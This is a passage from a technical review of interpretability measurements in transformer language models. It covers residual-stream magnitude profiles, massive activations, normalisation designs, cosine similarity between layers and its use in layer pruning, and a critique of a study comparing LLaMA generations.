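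The exact layer may depend on the method. Shi and colleagues used real tasks and looked for the sudden jump from one layer to the next, which they place at layer 6 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 7 in its instruction-tuned version. Mao and colleagues used sequences of five random tokens and looked for the MLP output in which some coordinate exceeded 100. They place it in the second layer of a reasoning model that DeepSeek derived from Llama-3.1-8B. DeepSeek's further training could also have moved the layer, but we can't tell from these two studies whether it did.

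Which coordinates become massive depends largely on chance during training. McClendon and colleagues compared three Pythia-410m models that differed only in their random seed. The coordinates with the largest values were numbers 357, 130 and 966 in one model, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. So if two unrelated models have massive activations in different coordinates, that isn't evidence that they process text differently.

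The size of the largest coordinates also depends partly on training settings. In McClendon and colleagues' experiments with a 51-million-parameter model, the peak value was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, so quadrupling the decay would roughly halve the peak. In the Pythia series, the ratio of the largest coordinate to the median increased with model size from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. However, this ratio can rise during training even while the largest coordinate is falling, if the median falls faster.

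### How the choice of average changes a profile

Each hidden state in LLaMA-3.2-1B has 2,048 coordinates. If 2,047 of them have an absolute value of 0.5, their combined length is about 22.6. If the remaining coordinate is 400, the length of the whole hidden state rises to about 400.6, so that coordinate almost entirely determines the token's profile.

Averaging over tokens can spread this effect to the whole profile. In the following invented example, a text has a first token, three ordinary words and a full stop. The first token and the full stop develop massive activations in layer 2 and lose most of them before the end of the network.

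| Length of the hidden state after | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 16 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 10 | 400 | 400 | 60 |
| Each of the three words | 10 | 11 | 20 | 40 |
| Full stop | 10 | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| Mean of all five tokens | 10 | 126.6 | 132 | 46 |
| Mean without the first token | 10 | 58.3 | 65 | 42.5 |
| Median of all five tokens | 10 | 11 | 20 | 40 |

Between layers 16 and 32, the mean falls by 65 per cent and the mean without the first token falls by 35 per cent, but the median doubles. Leaving out the first token only partly corrects the mean, because the full stop also distorts it. The median follows the ordinary words but does not reflect the massive activations at all, so showing both requires a separate profile for each token.

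The mean norm also depends on the length of the text. A first token whose hidden state has a norm of 400 adds 80 to the mean of a five-token text but only 0.4 to that of a 1,000-token text. Two models can therefore appear to have different profiles just because one analyst used short prompts and the other used long documents.

Relative contributions are less sensitive to massive activations in most layers. Once a token's stream is very long, its ratio is close to zero, and one such token among 100 can lower the mean by at most 1 per cent of the typical value. The effect can be much larger in the layer that creates the massive activation. If a stream of length 10 receives an addition of length 400, the ratio is 40, which raises the mean over 100 tokens by 0.4. The layer could then look unusually active even though only one token received an unusually large addition.

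Massive activations affect a model's accuracy, however, so they are not measurement noise. When Fahradyan and colleagues set the six largest activations in Pythia-160M to zero, its accuracy fell from 41.2 to 21.1 per cent. Zeroing six random ones left it at 40.6 per cent. They also cite earlier work in which replacing massive activations with their average values made almost no difference. The model's performance thus depends on their presence but little on how they vary from text to text. An analyst can therefore leave them out of the profile to see how ordinary tokens develop, as long as the report mentions the omission.

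### Designs that change the profile

Where a model applies normalisation affects both the stream's length and the meaning of a relative contribution. The table lists the main designs that *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) compares or examines.

| Design | What it normalises | Effect on lengths | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-Norm | the input of each sublayer | additions can have any length | Llama, Qwen |
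| Peri-Norm | the input and output of each sublayer | learned gains set the length of each addition | Gemma 2, GLM-4 |
| Output normalisation | the output of each sublayer | learned gains set the length of each addition | OLMo 2 |
| Original Post-Norm | the stream itself after each addition | the stream returns to a length set by the gains | the 2017 transformer |
| Layer-Norm Scaling | the input of each sublayer, then divides it by $\sqrt{l+1}$ | deeper sublayers receive shorter inputs | experimental models |

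Normalising a sublayer's output discards its original length. In Gemma 2, a large relative contribution from an MLP therefore reflects the layer's learned gains and the current length of the stream. In Llama, it reflects the MLP's weights and how strongly the input activates them. The two models could have identical profiles for different reasons, and their sublayers could compute similar directions even if the profiles differ.

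Srivastava and Kanan trained several of these designs on the same data and measured the variance of the stream at the end of 1.3-billion-parameter models. When the mean is near zero, the square root of the ratio of two variances gives the ratio of lengths. By this conversion, the final stream was about 1.9 times as long with Pre-Norm as with Layer-Norm Scaling. Their own design, LayerRoPE, made the stream about twice as long as plain Pre-Norm did. Adding LayerRoPE to Peri-Norm made the stream almost ten times as long.

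These ratios may not carry over to ordinary models because the researchers trained without weight decay. McClendon and colleagues showed the effect of weight decay by continuing to train a model from near the peak of its activation scale. The median size of its activations kept rising without weight decay but fell with it, even at a constant learning rate.

### Whether growth is a defect or encodes depth

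Many researchers regard the growth of hidden states across depth as a defect, sometimes called the "curse of depth". The longer the hidden state, the less each new layer changes its direction. Length also weakens the training signal, because a gradient passing back through a normalisation shrinks in inverse proportion to the root mean square of the vector. McClendon and colleagues confirmed this by removing large coordinates one at a time and finding that the product of the gradient's length and the root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. Layer-Norm Scaling is one attempted remedy. Another is Attention Residuals, a 2026 design that keeps lengths bounded by replacing the plain sum of all earlier outputs with a learned weighting.

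Srivastava and Kanan argue instead that growth reflects a code for depth. They examined the gains $\gamma$ of the normalisation layers in 16 models from nine families. In Llama-2-7B, the gains before the MLPs increase almost steadily with depth, and about 99 per cent of the coordinates follow the same curve. The remaining 1 per cent gradually change the gain vector's direction from layer to layer. Most of the other models show a version of this pattern, but Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 7B do not. The gains before attention show no clear pattern in any of the Pre-Norm models.

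LayerRoPE builds such a pattern into the model. Instead of learning separate gains for each layer, it uses one shared vector and adjusts it by depth:

$$\gamma_l = e^{\alpha}\,(l+1)^{\beta}\,R_l\,\gamma$$

The model learns $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and $R_l$ rotates pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on the layer. The design applies these gains to both the input and the output of every sublayer. At 1.3 billion parameters, it matched a Pre-Norm model's loss with an estimated 3.4 times less computation. In a separate test with narrow networks of 48 to 512 layers, it had the lowest loss at every depth, while plain Pre-Norm got worse between 384 and 512 layers.

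These experiments are good evidence that a long stream doesn't have to harm training, but weaker evidence that growth encodes depth. Srivastava and Kanan found their pattern in the gains, not in the hidden states, and folding the gains into the next matrix doesn't change the model's output. Normalisation also removes the stream's length before each sublayer, so that length can't give the sublayer information about its depth.

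The trained LayerRoPE models scale down what each sublayer reads and scale up what it writes, whereas in most existing models the gains on what the MLP reads increase with depth. The improvement could come from controlling how much each sublayer reads and writes, whether or not the resulting lengths serve as a code.

### Step length and correct answers

Lengths may also carry information about individual answers. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured how far hidden states move while a model writes out its solution. They calculated one step between neighbouring tokens at the same layer and another between neighbouring layers at the same token:

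$$\Delta_{\text{time}} = \lVert h_t^l - h_{t-1}^l\rVert, \qquad \Delta_{\text{layer}} = \lVert h_t^l - h_t^{l-1}\rVert$$

The StALT score averages the token steps over the whole answer and gives more weight to layers with large layer steps. The weights come from a softmax over the unscaled lengths of the layer steps. In the Qwen3 models, this softmax puts nearly all the weight on a single layer for each token. Rescaling the residual stream also changes the score, so raw values from unrelated models are not comparable.

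The table gives results for Qwen3-4B as AUC values, where 0.5 is chance level. GSM8K and MATH-500 contain maths problems, and GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions.

| Predictor of a correct answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| StALT | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Length of token steps | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Cosine between neighbouring tokens | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
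| Length of layer steps | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Cosine between neighbouring layers | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Shorter answer | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The low cosine scores don't fully support Furuya and Tanimura's conclusion that the signal lies mainly in the size of the movement and not in its direction. An AUC of 0.17 means that correct answers usually have lower cosines, so reversing the ranking would give an AUC of 0.83. With the ranking reversed, direction is as informative as length on GSM8K in all three Qwen3 models they tested. On the other test sets, the plain length of token steps still outperforms the reversed cosine, but by at most 0.07.

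The result also depends on the model. For gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the token cosine scored 0.64 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 0.60 for StALT and 0.42 for the length of token steps. Measures of direction often did better for models without special training for long reasoning. On MATH-500, the cosine between neighbouring layers scored 0.77 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.71 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while StALT scored 0.54 and 0.56.

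Preferring shorter answers worked about as well as StALT on both maths sets. StALT still separated correct from incorrect answers when Furuya and Tanimura compared only answers of similar length, so it captures more than length. But most of its signal comes from movement between tokens. The layer steps, which are closest to a magnitude profile, were weak predictors on their own.

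## Cosine similarity between the layers of one model

Magnitude profiles leave out the direction of the hidden states. To follow direction through a network, researchers compute the cosine similarity between the same token's hidden states at two layers. The average over $N$ tokens gives a score for layers $i$ and $j$:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{h_{i,t}\cdot h_{j,t}}{\lVert h_{i,t}\rVert\,\lVert h_{j,t}\rVert}$$

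When $j = i+1$, the score is the adjacent-layer cosine, which compares a layer's input with its output. Calculating the score for every pair of layers gives the layer-by-layer matrix, which has ones on the diagonal.

### Why neighbouring layers score high

Suppose a layer with relative contribution $r$ adds a vector $u$ to a stream $h$ at an angle $\theta$. If we set the length of $h$ to 1, the dot product of the old and new streams is $1 + r\cos\theta$, and the new stream has length $\sqrt{1+2r\cos\theta+r^2}$. The adjacent-layer cosine is therefore

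$$\cos(h,\,h+u) = \frac{1+r\cos\theta}{\sqrt{1+2r\cos\theta+r^2}}$$

For a perpendicular addition this becomes $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. For any $r$ below 1, the cosine can't fall below $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, whatever the direction of the addition.

| Relative contribution | Cosine if the addition is perpendicular | Lowest possible cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 0.3 | 0.958 | 0.954 |
| 0.5 | 0.894 | 0.866 |
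| 0.8 | 0.781 | 0.600 |

High values are therefore a consequence of the architecture. A layer that adds a vector 0.3 times as long as the stream will score above 0.95 no matter what it computes. When the added vector is much shorter than the stream, its direction barely affects the cosine. A vector that points exactly along the stream gives a cosine of 1 however long it is.

*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) uses a fixed threshold, classing later layers as "idle" when the cosine similarity between adjacent layers exceeds 0.95. In one model, layers 23 to 28 met this criterion. At that threshold, a layer could add a perpendicular vector almost a third as long as the residual stream and still count as idle.

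In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) tracked the cosine similarity between layer inputs and outputs while training one model with pre-norm and one with post-norm. The pre-norm model had higher similarity, but the comparison covers only early training because the post-norm model diverged after about 26 billion tokens.

The formula applies only to the residual stream. Attention outputs, which Horawalavithana and colleagues recorded in the LLaMA models, don't contain the previous layer's vector, so no comparable effect raises their cosines towards 1.

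### Distant layers

Small changes in direction accumulate across layers. If ten consecutive layers each make a relative contribution of 0.3, perpendicular to everything before it, the cosine between adjacent layers is 0.958, but the cosine between the first input and the last output is only 0.65. After twenty such layers, it is 0.42.

The lengths of the hidden states provide a baseline for these values. Let $U$ be the sum of everything that the model adds to a token's stream between layers $i$ and $j$, so that $h_j = h_i + U$. Then

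$$\cos(h_i, h_j) = \frac{\lVert h_i\rVert}{\lVert h_j\rVert} + \frac{h_i\cdot U}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert}$$

The second term is zero if the additions are perpendicular to $h_i$. If the stream also doubles in length, the cosine between the earlier and later hidden states is 0.5. A higher value means that the additions, taken together, reinforced the earlier state, and a lower one that they partly cancelled it. Any stream that grows through perpendicular additions produces a matrix that is bright near the diagonal and fades with distance, so this pattern needs no special explanation.

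In *OrthoRank*, Shin, Oh and Oh (2025) found that the hidden states of an ordinary token, the one at position 50, were similar at neighbouring layers and dissimilar at distant ones in both Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. For the first token in Mistral-7B, however, the cosine stayed close to 1 between all layers after layer 2. In Llama-2-13B, the first token's hidden states after layer 4 formed groups of layers, with cosines close to 1 within each group and nearly 0.8 between groups.

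Shin and colleagues connect the first token's stability to its massive activations. They take the vectors just after the normalisation before attention. Each layer's normalisation has its own learned gains, so the cosines they report are not exactly those of the residual stream. The contrast between the two tokens is still large enough that an analyst should report the first token separately, as with magnitude profiles.

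### Parts that all hidden states share

A large component shared by all hidden states raises the cosine between any two of them. For example, the vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) share the component (3, 0, 0), while their individual components, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), are perpendicular. Their dot product is 9 and each has length $\sqrt{10}$, so their cosine is 0.9. If these were one token's hidden states at two layers, the component specific to that token would have turned by 90 degrees, but the cosine would still be 0.9.

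The size of the shared part differs greatly between models. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through three models and compared the last token's hidden states for different prompts at the same layer. The average cosine was about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and about 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B, while unrelated directions would average close to zero. These averages changed little with depth, though the comparison left out the final layer, where an extra normalisation alters the vectors drastically.

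In the simple model above, a cosine of 0.8 means the shared part is twice as long as the individual parts, and a cosine of 0.2 means it is half as long. A cosine of 0.8 between two texts would be ordinary in Pythia but unusual in Llama. Raw cosines from different models are therefore not on a common scale, even when each cosine compares vectors from the same model.

One remedy is centring, which subtracts each layer's mean hidden state, computed over many tokens or texts, from every vector at that layer. The sample needs to be large. With only the two vectors in the example, centring leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), whose cosine is −1. With 1,000 vectors built in the same way, the centred cosine would be −0.001, close to the 0 expected for unrelated individual parts.

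Centring doesn't remove a massive activation that appears at only a few tokens, because the mean over all tokens barely reflects it. The analyst can instead leave out those tokens or set the outlier coordinates to zero before computing the cosine. It is best to report the scores with and without the correction, since the model may depend on the shared part.

### LLaDA-8B and DREAM-7B

LLaDA-8B shows how much a single coordinate can affect the cosine similarity between layers. It is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Its architecture is almost the same as Llama-3.1-8B's. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) computed the cosine similarity between every pair of layers within each model, using 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Llama's early layers were clearly distinct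 and its later layers more alike. In LLaDA, almost all layers were very similar, and early layers more than 15 positions apart were nearly identical.

Much of this similarity comes from coordinate 3848 of LLaDA's hidden states. Its value is up to five times the next largest, and it is high at every position in the text. Llama's massive activations occur only at certain tokens. When Conzelmann and colleagues set coordinate 3848 to zero in the cosine calculation, LLaDA's layers became less similar, though still more similar than Llama's. Removing Llama's largest coordinate hardly changed Llama's similarity matrix.

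LLaDA depends on this coordinate. On a small set of GSM8K problems, removing it from the running model reduced LLaDA's accuracy from 83 per cent to zero, and the model repeated single words endlessly. Removing Llama's largest coordinate lowered its accuracy by 4 percentage points. LLaDA's early layers did tolerate the loss of other weights, however. When half of all weights were deleted, taking more from the early layers gave LLaDA 8.4 per cent better results than taking more from the late ones, but gave Llama 8.4 per cent worse results.

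Conzelmann and colleagues conclude that high similarity has more than one cause. A layer may have learned little and pass its input on almost unchanged, or training may have built up a few dominant directions that hide everything else. They argue from the distribution of the weight matrices' eigenvalues that the second cause applies to LLaDA's early layers, which were trained too strongly rather than too little.

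DREAM-7B is also a diffusion model, but its developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model, and trained it further on masked text. Its cosine matrix looks almost identical to Qwen's, so in this case the starting weights mattered more than the later training objective. To test the objective on its own, Conzelmann and colleagues trained two 160-million-parameter models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, one with the diffusion objective and one with the left-to-right objective. They attribute LLaDA's layer pattern to diffusion training based on this comparison.

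### Local and distributed similarity

Left-to-right models also differ from one another. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, computed the full matrix for five models, again on 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Layers mainly resembled their neighbours in the Llama, OLMo and Mistral models, but similarity extended across much of the network in the Qwen models.

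Their Representation Locality Score is $-\log_2 \bar S$, where $\bar S$ is the average cosine over all pairs of different layers. A higher score indicates more local similarity. The last column gives the average cosine, calculated from the score.

| Model | Layers | Locality score | Average cosine between layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.149 | 0.45 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 32 | 0.941 | 0.52 |
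| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 40 | 0.926 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0.685 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 0.644 | 0.64 |

The two Qwen models are close together and clearly separate from the rest, which suggests a family trait, though its cause is less clear. Yun and colleagues did not centre the hidden states, so a component that persists through all layers, like the one in LLaDA, would also produce a low locality score. A stream that grows less with depth would have the same effect, because of the length ratio above. Yun and colleagues also caution that high similarity does not necessarily mean that two layers perform the same function.

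The training data can also change the pattern. Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, trained the same small image transformer on two datasets. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the early layers changed the representation quickly, while the later layers' representations were highly similar to one another. On the much larger ImageNet, similarity fell rapidly with the distance between layers throughout the network.

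### Choosing layers to remove

The main practical use of these cosines has been to make models smaller. If a layer's output points in almost the same direction as its input, deleting the layer might do little harm. Several groups developed this idea in 2024.

Men and colleagues defined a layer's Block Influence as 1 minus the adjacent-layer cosine, and deleted the layers with the lowest values. Removing 10 of the 40 layers of Llama-2-13B lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 55.0 to 52.2. Other abilities declined much more. Removing 27 per cent of Llama-2-7B's parameters lowered its MMLU score only from 45.4 to 44.0, but lowered its score on a summarisation test from 19.4 to 0.7.

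They also tried ranking layers by the length of the addition divided by the length of the new stream, which worked almost as well. This is expected because, when the addition is perpendicular to the old stream, that ratio is the sine of the angle by which the stream turns. Block Influence is 1 minus the cosine of the same angle, so both measures rank layers in the same order.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole blocks of consecutive layers. They converted the cosine into an angular distance,

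$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\big(\cos(h_i, h_{i+n})\big)$$

and looked for the starting layer $i$ at which a block of $n$ layers turned the last token's hidden state the least. After deleting the block, they repaired some of the damage with a short round of further training, known as healing. MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat and then collapsed to chance. The collapse came after the removal of 45 to 55 per cent of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35 per cent in Mistral-7B, 25 per cent in Phi-2 and 20 per cent in the first Qwen models.

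The smallest distances were usually in the deeper half of the network, but blocks that included the final layer had the largest or nearly the largest distances. Men and colleagues traced the final layer's importance in Llama-2-7B to its MLP. Deleting that MLP raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 7.6 to 12.4, while deleting the attention sublayer raised it only to 7.7.

Gromov and colleagues found that deleting the deepest layers except the last, then healing the model, worked nearly as well as choosing which block to delete by angular distance. Removing any layers hurt performance on maths problems and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. The researchers inferred that shallow layers probably store much of a model's knowledge and that deep layers matter for reasoning.

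Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models*, explained why cosine similarity suits this purpose better than dot products or Euclidean distance. The vectors in the residual stream get longer with depth, so dot products make deep layers look more similar and Euclidean distances make early layers look more similar. They also found that cosine similarity selected the same layers whatever texts they used, while ranking layers by how much perplexity rose after removing them gave different results on different texts.

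The choice of layers to remove also depends on how a method uses the similarity matrix. Yun and colleagues grouped similar layers into clusters and spread the deletions across the clusters. The intact Qwen3-8B had an average perplexity of 13.7 on three sets of texts. With 7 of its 36 layers removed, the average was 27.9 with their method and 262.7 with Block Influence. The gain was also large for Mistral-Nemo-12B, where similarity is local. With 11 of its 40 layers removed, perplexity was 50.9 with their method and 357.9 with Block Influence. The gain was much smaller for Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. The size of the gain therefore doesn't simply follow the locality score.

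### How a small change can be essential

A high cosine shows that a layer changes the hidden state only slightly, but the change can still matter because later layers can amplify it. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) proves this using a score equal to 1 minus the cosine. For any set of distinct labelled texts and any $\epsilon > 0$, the paper shows how to construct a transformer that labels every text correctly and in which one layer scores $\epsilon$ and all others score higher. Removing that one layer makes every label wrong.

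The proof starts from a model with three layers and hidden states of width three. The model chooses class 0 if the first coordinate is larger than the second, and class 1 otherwise. The third coordinate doesn't affect the choice. In the example below, the correct answer is class 0 and the hidden state starts at (0, 1, 0).

| Layer | What it does | Hidden state afterwards | Cosine between input and output |
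|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | adds 10 to the third coordinate | (0, 1, 10) | 0.100 |
| 2 | adds 1 to the first coordinate | (1, 1, 10) | 0.995 |
| 3 | adds ten times the first coordinate to itself and subtracts 10 from the third | (11, 1, 0) | 0.108 |

The final state gives class 0. Without layer 2, the first coordinate stays at zero, so layer 3 has nothing to amplify and the final state is (0, 1, 0), which gives class 1. Replacing 10 with a larger number brings the cosine of layer 2 as close to 1 as desired.

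The example works because layer 3 amplifies the small change from layer 2, and because layers 1 and 3 make large changes to a coordinate that is irrelevant to the answer, which lowers their cosines. The general proof uses more coordinates to handle any number of classes. Hinostroza and colleagues argue that normalisation doesn't fix the problem with cosine, because suitable gains and shifts can cancel the normalisation in this construction.

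A theorem of this kind shows only that something can happen. To find out how often it does, the researchers removed layers one at a time from the 32-layer models OLMo, Mistral and Pythia and measured accuracy on ten datasets, including general text, code, maths and multiple-choice questions. Layer 16 of OLMo had a high cosine, which usually marks a layer as dispensable, but removing it reduced accuracy by 66 per cent on average and left the model at chance on a set of difficult science questions.

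Across the 28 middle layers of each model, the correlation between the cosine score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. A negative correlation is expected, since removing a layer that changes the direction of the residual stream more should reduce accuracy more. But the relationship is weak. Squaring the correlations shows that the score accounts for about 21, 5 and 2 per cent of the variation. The correlations exclude the first two and last two layers, which are easy to recognise as important, and so describe the layers for which a measure is most needed.

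They also ranked the layers by both measures. The cosine rank was wrong in 93.8 per cent of cases. That figure overstates how poorly cosine similarity did, because a random ordering of 28 layers would be wrong in 96.4 per cent of cases and many layers differ too little in accuracy for their exact rank to mean much. The share of large errors, 53.6 per cent, is a fairer figure, though it depends on where the researchers set the threshold for a large error.

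The importance of a layer also varied with the task, although the cosine scores were nearly the same for all datasets. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced its accuracy by about 41 per cent on maths instructions and about 1 per cent on code. Removing layer 23 of Mistral improved its accuracy on maths by about 25 per cent and reduced it on code by about 6 per cent. The stability of the scores, which Chen and colleagues found reassuring, can therefore also mean that cosine similarity does not reflect what a task requires.

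This affects Gromov and colleagues' conclusion about reasoning, because some of the apparent need for every layer came from removing the wrong ones. When Hinostroza and colleagues used cosine similarity to choose which layers to remove from Llama-3-8B, performance on HellaSwag and the maths problems of GSM8K fell early, as in the original study. When they instead removed the layers that mattered least for accuracy on each task's training set, the model kept more than 75 per cent of its HellaSwag accuracy after losing 22 per cent of its layers, and its GSM8K accuracy fell only slightly after it lost two layers.

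### What still speaks for cosine

Computing cosine similarity takes much less time than testing each layer. One pass over the texts scores every layer, whereas measuring the loss of accuracy takes a separate pass for each one. Hinostroza and colleagues report that removing a quarter of Llama-3-8B took an average of 8.6 minutes with cosine similarity and 4.6 hours with accuracy measurements.

It is also safer when the smaller model's future tasks are unknown. The table gives the average accuracy of Llama-3-8B on eight benchmarks with a quarter of the model removed and no healing.

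| How the researchers chose the layers | Average accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Intact model | 70.0 |
| Loss of accuracy, measured on samples from all eight benchmarks | 65.0 |
| Loss of accuracy, measured on one set of easy science questions | 63.2 |
| Cosine | 60.1 |
| Loss of accuracy, measured on general web text | 50.2 |

Testing layers directly gave the best result with suitable texts but a much worse one with unsuitable texts. With cosine similarity, the average stayed near 60 per cent regardless of the texts used.

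Healing removes most of the difference between the methods of choosing layers when the cuts are moderate. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect answers, models that had lost a quarter of their layers recovered to 60.5 with the accuracy-based choice and 59.6 with cosine, and even a random choice was competitive. With half the layers removed, the scores were 42.2 for accuracy, 31.2 for cosine and 20.5 for random choice. Cosine therefore does help identify which layers a model can spare, but a model's recovery after losing 25 per cent of its layers is poor evidence of this.

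*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compares Block Influence with another measure of a layer's effect on the stream, a score based on how much removing the layer changes the model's overall effective depth. Block Influence better predicted which layers could be removed without raising perplexity.

The layers that a model can do without may not be fixed. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) notes that most studies of language models find the greatest redundancy in the middle and later layers, but it also cites recent work on Llama and Qwen models in which the pattern changed substantially with the objective used to rank layers. Direct removal has a related limitation, because a layer's importance depends on which others are present. In Mistral, deleting the eight layers with the lowest initial importance for maths left an accuracy of 0.22. Deleting layers one at a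 time and measuring importance again after each step selected different layers and left an accuracy of 0.44.

Work by Jiang and colleagues supports using cosine similarity to describe how representations change with depth, whether or not it also measures a layer's importance. They compared each layer of their image transformer with the last layer, using both centred cosine similarity and CKA, which compares the relations between inputs. The two measures changed with depth in nearly the same way. A rotation between layers would lower the cosine but leave CKA unchanged, so the agreement suggests that there was little rotation.

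They attribute this to the residual connections and tested the explanation on nine-layer networks without attention, trained to recognise handwritten digits. Cosine and CKA agreed when the networks had residual connections, but without them CKA no longer matched either the cosine or the accuracy of the final classifier applied to each layer. If the same holds in large language models, an analyst comparing layers within one model can use cosine, which is simpler and gives a score for every token. However, the direct comparison with CKA used only small networks and a 12-layer image transformer, whose vectors were centred. Raw cosines from a model with a large shared component, such as LLaDA-8B or Pythia, could behave quite differently.

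## LLaMA-1, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3: do different profiles show different processing?

In an April 2026 study, Horawalavithana and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used magnitude profiles and adjacent-layer cosines to explain why three generations of LLaMA answer the same questions differently. They built three vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write an answer. Each joined a LLaMA model to CLIP, an image encoder, through a projector, a small network that turns CLIP's output into vectors the language model can read.

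All three systems trained on the same data, first captioning scientific plots and then answering one of three sets of questions. The researchers describe the image encoder as constant, but the captioning stage updated it along with the projector and the language model. The systems therefore started with the same encoder but may have ended with slightly different ones.

Newer LLaMA models were not always more accurate. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, accuracy was 71.8 per cent with LLaMA-1 and 68.4 per cent with LLaMA-3. Accuracy rose with each generation only on VQA-Scene, which asks yes/no questions about clip-art scenes. The researchers tested the systems on a random sample of 1,000 of these questions and took their layer measurements from the same systems.

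| Result on VQA-Scene | LLaMA-1 | LLaMA-2 | LLaMA-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (per cent) | 61.8 | 63.3 | 65.6 |
| Average confidence | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Correlation with LLaMA-1's score on each question | – | 0.907 | −0.266 |
| Correlation with LLaMA-2's score on each question | 0.907 | – | −0.209 |
| Peak of the magnitude profile | 82.2 | 46.5 | 14.6 |
| Adjacent-layer cosine, early and middle layers | about 0.1 to 0.2 | up to 0.36 | 0.15 to 0.39 in the early layers |
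| Adjacent-layer cosine, deep layers | near zero, sometimes negative | near zero, sometimes negative | gradually lower, never negative |

Confidence is the probability a model assigned to its answer. LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2 succeeded on almost the same questions, while LLaMA-3 tended to fail where they succeeded. The layer measurements use the vector after self-attention in each of the 32 layers. LLaMA-1's vectors were longest at layer 31 and shrank to a length of 50.2 in the last layer.

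### The argument from profiles to answers

The researchers' explanation has four steps:

1. The three models have different magnitude profiles and adjacent-layer cosines.
2. These measurements reflect how a model processes its input.
3. The models therefore process the questions differently. LLaMA-3 refines its answer a little at every layer, while the older models reorganise it in the deep layers.
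4. This helps explain why LLaMA-3 gets different questions right.

The researchers write only that the internal differences "may" explain the models' answers. They argue more confidently that two models will probably give different outputs if one has small activations and the other has large ones that vary a lot. Their own results count against this. At their peaks, LLaMA-1's vectors were 1.8 times as long as LLaMA-2's, yet the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.907. Rescaling a model's weights can also change the length of its hidden states without changing any of its answers.

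With only three models, it is also easy to find a property that matches the pattern of answers. LLaMA-3 differs from the other two in its cosines, but also in its vocabulary and MLP width, and all three differences fit the correlations equally well.

### Before or after the output projection

The researchers took their measurements at a point they call the "context layer output", which affects what the measurements can show. In Megatron-LM, the NVIDIA training code behind the NeMo software they used, that name refers to the vector before the output projection. A copy of the code hosted by Oak Ridge National Laboratory multiplies the attention weights by the values, joins the heads and stores the result as the context layer before applying the output projection.

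The name doesn't establish whether the vector was recorded before or after the output projection, because this file is older than the software in the study. NVIDIA's *core.transformer.attention*, a reference page for a newer version, lists the attention calculation and the output projection as separate parts of one self-attention module. Recording the whole module's output would give the vector after the projection, which would also fit the researchers' description of it as the final vector "after self-attention".

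The cosines are strong evidence that the vectors come from after the projection, because the sign of each layer's vector is arbitrary before it. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) also describes the invertible changes to a head's values, which include multiplying them by −1. Doing this to every head in layer 12 would reverse the sign of that layer's cosines with layers 11 and 13, if they were measured before the projection. An engineer could then remove every negative value from LLaMA-1's curve by choosing a sign for each layer in turn, without changing the model's answers.

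If the vectors came from before the projection, the 31 average cosines between neighbouring layers should be a random mixture of positive and negative values, because the initial weights are as likely to be positive as negative and nothing in training favours either sign. LLaMA-3 has no negative values, which would happen by chance in about one model in two billion. After the projection, all layers share the coordinates of the residual stream, so a long run of positive cosines is unsurprising.

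### What cosines between attention outputs can show

The researchers interpret a high cosine between neighbouring layers as a gradual change in the representation, and a low or negative one as a major transformation. This would make sense for the residual stream, which each layer updates. But the attention outputs of two layers are separate additions to that stream, so their cosine shows only whether they point in similar directions.

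For example, suppose the stream is (10, 0), attention in one layer adds (0, 1), attention in the next adds (0, −1), and the MLPs add nothing. The cosine between the two attention outputs is −1, the lowest possible, but the stream only moves to (10, 1) and back, so its adjacent-layer cosine is 0.995 at both steps.

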